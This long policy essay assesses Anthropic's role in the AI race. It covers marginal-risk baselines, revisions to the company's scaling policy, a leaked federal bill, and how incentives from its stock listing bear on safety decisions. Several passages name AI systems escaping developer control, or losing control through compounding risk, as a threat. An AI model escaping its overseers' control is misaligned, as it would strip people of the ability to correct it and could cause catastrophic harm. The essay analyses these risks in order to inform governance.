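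They begin by granting the racers' premises that such systems are feasible soon, that whoever controls them could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that others are racing or will. The racers see this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In the illustrative payoffs, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

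Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is much more dangerous than these numbers suggest, even for the winner. A country in a hurry might lose control of its own AI systems, or a rival might attack it to prevent it from winning. Someone might use obedient AI to seize power, rapid changes might break down one institution after another, or people might gradually hand over control to machines without any single failure. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one must still consider the others. They also question whether the winner would dominate the losers, and argue that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at less risk.

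Suppose the danger lowers a lone racer's result from 4 to 2.5, and the result when both race from 2 to 0.5. A country that expects its rival to hold back should now hold back too, since 3 is better than 2.5. It should race only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to race. The decision then depends on what the rival will do, and a country can influence that by not racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

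A company can make a weaker version of this reply. OpenAI and Google are already building frontier models, and there is no sign that they would stop if Anthropic did. A company also can't sign a treaty or send inspectors into a rival's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. A developer can also stay near the frontier without racing in their sense, if it actually lets safety override speed.

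Their point about what happens after the race applies fully to companies. Many of the dangers they list could arise long after someone builds the first general system, so a careful company winning the race would not be enough to prevent them. Companies also help to persuade governments that there is a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei have both tied a more democratic world to democracies winning the race, and that OpenAI has opposed certain rules, arguing that they would hurt America against China. President Trump has used the prospect of China catching up as an argument for lighter regulation, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion and wants tighter export controls, so that American companies have enough of a lead to be careful. But he can't control whether a government acts on his call for care or only on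 his warning about the rivalry, so an estimate of *a* should include the pressure that comes from governments.

### The charge that Anthropic's founders started it

Some critics in the AI safety community believe that Anthropic's founders did their worst damage before they founded the company. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that led to ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued for building larger models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that OpenAI could use its lead to make them safe.

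In January 2020 he and several colleagues published the scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers increase data, computing power and model size. Most of Anthropic's seven founders were co-authors. That June OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside customers. In response, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their bosses to do the same. The critics add that the founders also helped develop the training method, based on human feedback, that later made such models pleasant enough to sell.

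The founders' side has two main replies. The first is that somebody else would soon have scaled up language models anyway. Hao's account counts against this, because Google had invented the underlying design but didn't commit itself until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT. The second is that safety research needed larger models. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the team published a guide that competitors could follow to make their models more capable.

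The charge also has weaknesses. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work at OpenAI, and Alec Radford had already shown with GPT-1 that the approach worked, so OpenAI would probably have kept scaling without Amodei's circle, though more slowly. The rush of investment followed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after Anthropic's founders had left. By then Anthropic had a working model of its own and was holding it back. One critic guesses that OpenAI as a whole brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much of that each person caused.

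The episode does show fairly well how a lead can disappear. OpenAI planned to get ahead and use the lead to work on safety. It got the lead, began selling access to GPT-3 within months, and helped bring in the competitors it had hoped to stay ahead of. Anyone who now proposes to take the lead first and be careful later should be able to explain what would prevent this from happening again.

For a decision about Anthropic's future, only the speed it adds from now on matters. In the earlier example of a firm that closes, the world lost 6% of its frontier work. If that figure held for Anthropic, work that takes five years with the company would take about four months longer without it. Those four months would account for the two points in the worked example if each month of lost preparation added half a point of risk. At that rate, Anthropic's presence would have to shorten the time for preparation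 by nine months to cancel its whole benefit.

Anthropic could contribute to those nine months indirectly as well as through its own work. Every good model it releases gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release theirs sooner, and its sales help convince investors that the next round of data centres will pay. The four-month estimate is therefore closer to a minimum. The best evidence of how much larger the true figure is would be rivals bringing a release forward after an Anthropic launch, or holding one back after an Anthropic delay.

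### Whether rivals copy good behaviour

Anthropic's main answer to the charge that it accelerates AI development is the "race to the top" that Amodei described in his reply to Calvin. Safety frameworks are the best example of this. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

The order of events fits the claim, but others were also pressing companies to adopt such policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea and promoting it to several companies. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks, and many of the later ones appeared around the February 2025 deadline.

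Anthropic's lead probably mattered to OpenAI and Google. It gave them a finished example and made it harder for them to say that nobody could write a framework. The promise to governments better explains why other companies followed after Seoul. Anthropic's contribution was therefore real but much smaller than the whole spread of frameworks. Without Anthropic, the first frameworks might have come six months or a year later and contained less.

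SaferAI scored nine of the twelve safety frameworks it examined at 21% or lower, which suggests that companies copied the form of these documents more readily than the safeguards. Some frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor lacks them. An estimate of b has to subtract any such weakening that spreads from one company to another.

### What lobbying achieved

Unlike an example, a law binds companies that have no wish to be careful. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish safety frameworks, a practice that Anthropic had started among developers.

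Anthropic's share of the credit for the law is less clear. It endorsed SB 53 only days before the legislature's final vote. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had spent two years on the subject, and Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned an expert report after vetoing a tougher bill in 2024. Anthropic first asked for weaker enforcement in that earlier bill, then concluded that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Its support for SB 53 may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, since he could point to a frontier developer that supported it. But no public evidence shows that he would have vetoed the bill otherwise.

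The same caution applies to claims about a firm's influence on federal policy. Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. A vote that lopsided is poor evidence that any single company changed the outcome.

### The leaked bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill is a better test of how the company uses its influence, because Anthropic chose the text. Staff had been showing the draft privately to members of Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

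The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

Under the disputed part, the government could block a dangerous model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

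Hashim compares this unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, so Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and give Commerce no power to set stronger standards later. Nathan Calvin, the advocate who drew up the list of Anthropic's conduct, thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model.

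Bullock was less severe than most of the bill's critics. In comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered. He liked its provisions on auditors' access to information. He also thought that someone who cared about safety might sensibly limit emergency powers if they expected a hostile president to abuse them.

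Anthropic had good reason to expect that. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz concludes from the same history that the company now fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on anyone. Both explanations are plausible, but for the race to the top the motive matters less than the result. If the bill had passed as written, a company that stays at the frontier partly to strengthen regulation would have used its position to weaken some of it.

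Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days, in a reply Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cimino said the draft put existing proposals into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. He conceded that the wording on state law was not precise enough, and said states should keep an important role in matters such as standards for evaluators. He defended a meaningful burden of proof for blocking models, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which even Mowshowitz considers a big improvement on earlier rules.

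Cimino also explained that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law. This shows how compromises made to win early laws can carry over into later ones. Supporters of the California laws accepted high thresholds as a compromise, and Anthropic reused them in a national bill after events had changed what people knew. Mowshowitz's reading is that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below them.

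In June, Anthropic wrote that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". By the end of November it had moved partly back towards that position. InfoCom reports that Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and a power to block both training and release when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Common Dreams describes the proposal as more detailed and explicit than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, though it also quotes lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence.

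Anthropic seems to have been influenced by others here as much as it influenced them. Its critics had attacked the draft for six weeks. On 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published his proposal, Representative Lori Trahan had announced that the FRONTIER Act would also leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its mind, but it can't claim to have led on that point.

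One of Amodei's new proposals may give a cleaner test of Anthropic's influence on its rivals. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. If OpenAI or Google adopts a similar delay before any law requires one, Anthropic's example will explain the decision much better than it explains the spread of safety frameworks. If neither does, Anthropic will have given up two weeks of a lead that typically lasts about seven weeks, and it will have to decide whether to keep waiting alone.

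## Judging a risky act that is defended as necessary for survival

Even someone who thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in it has to judge separately what the company may do to stay in business. A common case is a developer that weakens a safeguard, or a promise about safeguards, because its rivals are less strict. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax some protections. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 lets it cite competitors' risks to justify a release, as Stelling and colleagues noted. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. The reasoning is much the same each time: one company's precautions do little good if the others don't take them, so dropping them adds little danger.

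### Small compared with what

Total risk is the chance that some harm will happen. An act's marginal risk is the amount it adds relative to a baseline, so it can look large or small depending on the baseline chosen. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research centre GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines a developer could choose: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good figures for total risk.

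Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, draw a simpler distinction between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they mean.

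Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic was 1% in 2023, and each of ten later models adds half a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase over the models already on sale, even though the ten together have raised the chance from its 2023 level of 1% to 6%. These figures are invented, but Alaga and Chen fear this outcome from a shift towards post-AI baselines. They want developers to name their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the same warning about moving baselines.

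A post-AI baseline is still useful for deciding whether one more release matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends it for models that anyone can download, since a model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds very little risk. The paper also notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. The pre-AI baseline helps show whether the industry as a whole has become too dangerous.

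Someone who defends an act as necessary for survival needs to compare the world in which the firm acts with the world in which it doesn't. A rival's model matters only to the extent that people would otherwise have used it, with the same results.

Expressing the increase as a proportion can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A developer that lets itself raise the existing risk by a tenth can add more risk when the world is already more dangerous. It may add 0.1 percentage points when the existing risk is 1%, and 1 point when it is 10%.

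The same paper asks whether the baseline should include systems that competitors are expected to build later. If it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic comes close to including such systems when it defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". How avoidable those risks are depends partly on what the other developers expect Anthropic to do.

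The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the idea of judging an act by how much risk it adds to what others already create. The writer imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, or about 11% a year. Few people would excuse the laboratory on the grounds that others were just as careless. One reader replied that AI developers defend themselves differently, by claiming to improve the odds of a good future. The writer answered in the discussion that the post was aimed at institutions' use of the concept to excuse unacceptable risks. Both have a point. A developer that lowers the total risk doesn't need to argue that its own contribution is small, so a developer that argues this has moved to a weaker defence.

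The writer also argued that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. In another reader's example, each developer's share is much smaller. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, the first to build one decides the outcome, and each has only a 10% chance of making its system safe. The risk of catastrophe is then about 89%, compared with about 86% if one of the three had never existed. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds only about three points, even though together they make a catastrophe very likely.

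### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic's pledge to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The policy set required safeguards for each level of model ability, and Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

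There was always an exception, but at first it was very narrow. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments. The company widened the exception considerably in October 2024, as Williams and Freund note in a footnote to their analysis. After that, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

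Before Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with the safeguards it thinks it can manage alone and adds stronger ones if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections it already had, including filters against help with biological weapons. Security good enough to stop a government from stealing its models became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also stopped promising to make a written case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

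Anthropic's reason for giving up the pledge is a collective action problem. Everyone would be safer if all developers were careful, but one developer can't achieve this alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the survival argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would decide how fast everyone moved, and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account Anthropic gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to.

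Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, still contains two promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
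| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. But neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the survival argument is about. The evidence these promises require would also be hard to get, because the lead changes often and companies keep much of their work on unreleased models secret.

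### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, published a long defence of the new version on the day it came out and said he was speaking for himself. He had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when it set a goal that was hard but achievable. It got people across the company to cooperate on stopping users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts Anthropic would otherwise have done this as well. He thinks the next levels were too demanding. People generally took them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly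 for years, or slowing down almost as much.

Karnofsky says this distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down alone, which could be extremely damaging and, he thought, would do the public little good. He therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove it.

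Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still couldn't show convincingly that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a good commitment.

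Events in November 2026 partly support him. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models, according to a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The part of the threshold at issue requires capabilities to improve at twice their earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. A field that used to improve ninefold in a year would have to improve about 81-fold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reported that trading in Anthropic's shares was due to begin nine days later. It is hard to imagine the company telling investors this so soon before trading began if it would then have had to stop training.

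Anthropic's declaration that it had reached a dangerous level did not oblige it to stop anything. Under the current policy, it has to do ambitious security research, record and check all its critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that at least one outsider reviews. These measures are useful, but Anthropic is probably more willing to admit that it has reached a dangerous level because the admission now commits it to much less, and much of what was dropped protected the public.

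The pressure Karnofsky describes arose because the company that would suffer from a finding was also the one making it. Anthropic could have addressed this by keeping the consequence and letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky favours moving slowly on outside review because few organisations are both qualified and independent, and a company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer. These problems are real, but they don't show that removing the consequence was better than handing over the decision.

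### What staff had told people

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the common impression that it had bound itself to pause, but he stresses that the company could always revise the policy and that the text included the exception for careless rivals. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it. When he complained that Anthropic had broken its supposed assurance about not pushing the frontier, they answered that the assurance had been vague and that the scaling policy was the explicit commitment he should hold them to.

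This makes the change more serious than an ordinary revision. People who had stopped relying on one promise say that staff directed them to another, which the company later withdrew too. The critic also says staff had told him the company might revise the policy as it learned more, but never that it might make the policy conditional on what rivals did. Another critic said people had made career decisions based on the pledge.

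Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such claims, but he is surprised by how little detail he has seen about who promised what to whom. An employee whom critics quoted says they misread the quotation. The evidence is again mostly private conversation. But the company's policy used the phrase "public commitment" in its opening summary and put the exception for careless rivals in a footnote, so readers could reasonably have come away with the stronger impression.

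Williams and Freund started out critical and became more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think the pledge had given Anthropic a reason not to release a dangerous model, because breaking it would have caused a scandal. They don't think there would be the same reaction if Anthropic published a report admitting that the risk was too high and went ahead anyway.

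The new system's public goals have had some early success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. This fits Karnofsky's view that people work hard towards achievable targets, though Anthropic both chose the target and judged the result.

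### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI kept its safeguards as commitments and stated when it might relax them. Williams and colleagues reproduce that clause from OpenAI's April 2025 framework beside the one Anthropic had at the time.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a danger threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards |
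| Proof required | None specified | OpenAI must rigorously confirm it |
| Limit on added risk | Anthropic expects its own addition to be small | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm |
| Lowest permitted level | None specified | More protective than the rival |
| What the company must do publicly | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Acknowledge the change and share information showing that it is still more protective |

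OpenAI's conditions are stricter in most respects. Anthropic could act on a forecast, while OpenAI had to confirm that the rival had already acted and give outsiders something to check. Only Anthropic promised to seek a government remedy, which would have been the more useful response if all the careful companies were about to lower their standards together.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If its safeguards scored 80 on some scale and a careless competitor's scored 20, OpenAI could meet the requirement with a 21. The limit on added risk would have to prevent that drop, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it did. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could also allow all of them to weaken their safeguards at once.

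Other industries rarely let a company justify a risk by pointing to a more dangerous competitor. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more people. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art.

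### Checking the claim that nothing gets worse

In their brief, Williams and colleagues break such a claim into three steps that an assessor can check. The company has to show that the rival's model has dangerous capabilities, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. They found that company frameworks didn't explain how to do any of this.

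Developers have trouble measuring their own models' abilities, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it assessed whether its model could help people make biological weapons. They know even less about a competitor's model, because its published results may come from different tests or exaggerate its abilities. A company that overestimates a rival's model will wrongly think it has a reason to relax its own safeguards.

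Underestimating the rival's safeguards leads to the same mistake. Companies keep some protections secret, and outsiders can't learn everything a developer did before release by using the model. Two developers may also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Commercial pressure makes both errors more likely, since a company that wants to relax its safeguards benefits from believing its rival is dangerous and careless.

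A company that is right about its rival still has to show that the total risk would stay the same. That depends on how the harm would come about.

The company's argument is strongest when the risk is misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk. But this holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model and can easily switch to it. Many people know only the most famous products, and a model that anyone can download may need expensive computers and some skill to run. Using both models must also be no more helpful than using one, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because one may be strong where the other is weak. A popular developer can therefore add substantial misuse risk by relaxing its filters, even if a more dangerous model already exists.

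The harm from accidents depends much more on the number of people exposed. If a company's chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice or encourages a suicidal user, its customers are no safer because another company's chatbot is equally bad. If a company with 100 million users lowers its standard to match a rival with 10 million, it exposes ten times as many people as the rival did, which a feature-by-feature comparison of the two models would not show.

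The survival argument is weakest when the risk is loss of control. Each uncontrolled system is a separate chance of disaster, so the existence of a careless rival's model doesn't make Anthropic's any safer. A second dangerous model may add less to the risk of misuse, because a terrorist may need only one. Escaped systems might also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code or strategies.

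### How small risks add up

Suppose each model independently carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event. The chance that two models both avoid one is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the chance of at least one event is about 2%. For n models, that chance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of models | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

The tenth model raises the total by about 0.9 points, slightly less than the first did, so its developer can correctly say that it added less risk than the first developer. If every developer accepts an increase of up to one point, all ten models pass, and together they produce a risk that hardly anyone would have approved all at once.

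Independence is a strong assumption. If the ten models could fail only through one flaw they all shared, the chance of at least one event would stay at 1%, though a single event might involve all ten systems. Real models fall between these two cases, because developers copy one another's methods but train and supervise their systems differently. A company that claims its model adds almost nothing to the total risk is implying that the model's failures would almost always coincide with another's, and it should have to explain why.

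A single developer that releases ten models over a few years, each with a 1% risk, runs the same 9.6% total risk, even if it compares each release only with its previous one. Even a single 1% risk is large under the earlier per-act test, in which an act that raised the firm's chance of survival by ten percentage points could justify only a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable anyway.

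### Questions to put to any such act

*Is survival at stake?* The company should state what would probably happen if it didn't act, how soon, and how likely it would be to recover. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in 2026 and stayed in business. A pause of several years, though, could well have ended Anthropic's time as a frontier developer, so its old pledge might one day have threatened its survival. But Karnofsky said that he didn't think catastrophic risk from current systems was high, and that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. In February 2026, then, the company faced a possible future threat and a policy that made its daily work harder, which are reasons to revise the policy but don't amount to an emergency.

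*Would a safer act be enough?* Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used its exception if necessary. Karnofsky considered this and thought it wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He preferred to change early because staff would otherwise have had to work to two incompatible plans, and because he expected a last-minute exception to teach other companies that such promises don't count. Some smaller changes would have avoided both problems. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on the company's safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain level. Anthropic could also have promised a fixed pause of, say, two months, which would have given outsiders time to examine a dangerous model without committing the company to stop for years. A company that rejects such options should explain why each would have failed, because the survival argument can justify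 only the least dangerous act that would have kept the company going.

Anthropic's current rules provide some oversight. If the company judges the industry's total risk to be high and bases its decision to go ahead partly on how much risk it would add, it must report how it compares with competitors, what it expects to gain by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may also have to approve the report. But the company decides whether the total risk is high, and an Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy.

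An outside check has already proved useful. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that, on her reading of the evidence, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after the review. Outsiders had reached the conclusion first, though the timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had told investors that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it happened, according to the newsletter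 Ghosts in the Machine.

METR could do this because Anthropic gave it unusual access, which the company could withdraw. Anthropic also removed a great deal from METR's accompanying study of how fast the company's research is accelerating. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but a company could give the same reason for withholding the evidence behind almost any act it considered necessary for its survival. A reviewer with a legal right to see that evidence, whom the company could not choose or dismiss, could test the claim without publishing the details.

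## Working out what incentives the argument creates

An outside reviewer can check whether one risky act was necessary, but it is harder to see what happens when a developer, its rivals and its government all accept survival as a good excuse. If a hospital lets surgeons skip the safety checklist in emergencies, they will probably start to class more cases as emergencies. They needn't lie, because borderline cases look more urgent when treating them as urgent saves time. In the same way, accepting the survival argument as a general rule could do harm even if the argument is correct about one company in one month.

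### Inside the firm

In most companies, the sales staff and the safety staff openly want different things. Anthropic calls its commercial success central to its mission, so its sales staff can argue for a decision on both commercial and safety grounds. They can say that a price cut takes customers from a less careful rival, or that an earlier launch pays for research.

Anthropic made the same connection for investors in its stock-market filing, presenting the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose", which means developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic also told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve that purpose.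 It warned that its safety measures might let less constrained rivals improve their models faster, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports.

The warning describes a real cost. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. After six months without a release, all of Anthropic's models would be in the older group, which now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. A company that sells the same product for ten years can absorb a delay of that length.

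Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due within a year is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. In that quarter, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million.

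These figures are why delay feels dangerous to managers, but they don't show that a short delay would be fatal. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The flotation and an accompanying private share sale raised about $105 billion more. Together, these sums would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. A manager who says the company can't survive a two-month delay should have to explain why that money wouldn't be enough.

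#### Shareholders and staff

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November. The company sold them at $83, and they closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The new shareholders can't outvote the founders, who hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. Any pressure from the market will therefore come mainly through the share price, which affects how much the company can raise later and its staff's wealth.

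This arrangement protects the founders from investors who care only about profit, but it does less to protect anyone from the founders' own mistakes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors. It also nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make the directors' everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

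Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. So someone deciding in January whether a model needs another month of testing may have most of her savings in a stock that will fall if she says yes. She may well say yes anyway, but a company that wanted her judgement to be independent of the share price would not pay her this way.

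Anthropic's staff have pledged a good deal of their stock to charity, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges make greed a weaker explanation for their actions, but they don't remove the bias, because a person who plans to spend her shares on preventing catastrophe has an unselfish reason to want the price to rise. Pledging also brings some influence. According to Mowshowitz, the filing shows that employees get special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge.

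#### Winning and losing

Taken literally, Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" is false, since the company did safety research on the first Claude while holding the model back. The comment is also dangerous for a developer to believe, because only one company can be in first place, the lead has changed about every seven weeks, and every developer that believes the comment has to overtake whoever is ahead.

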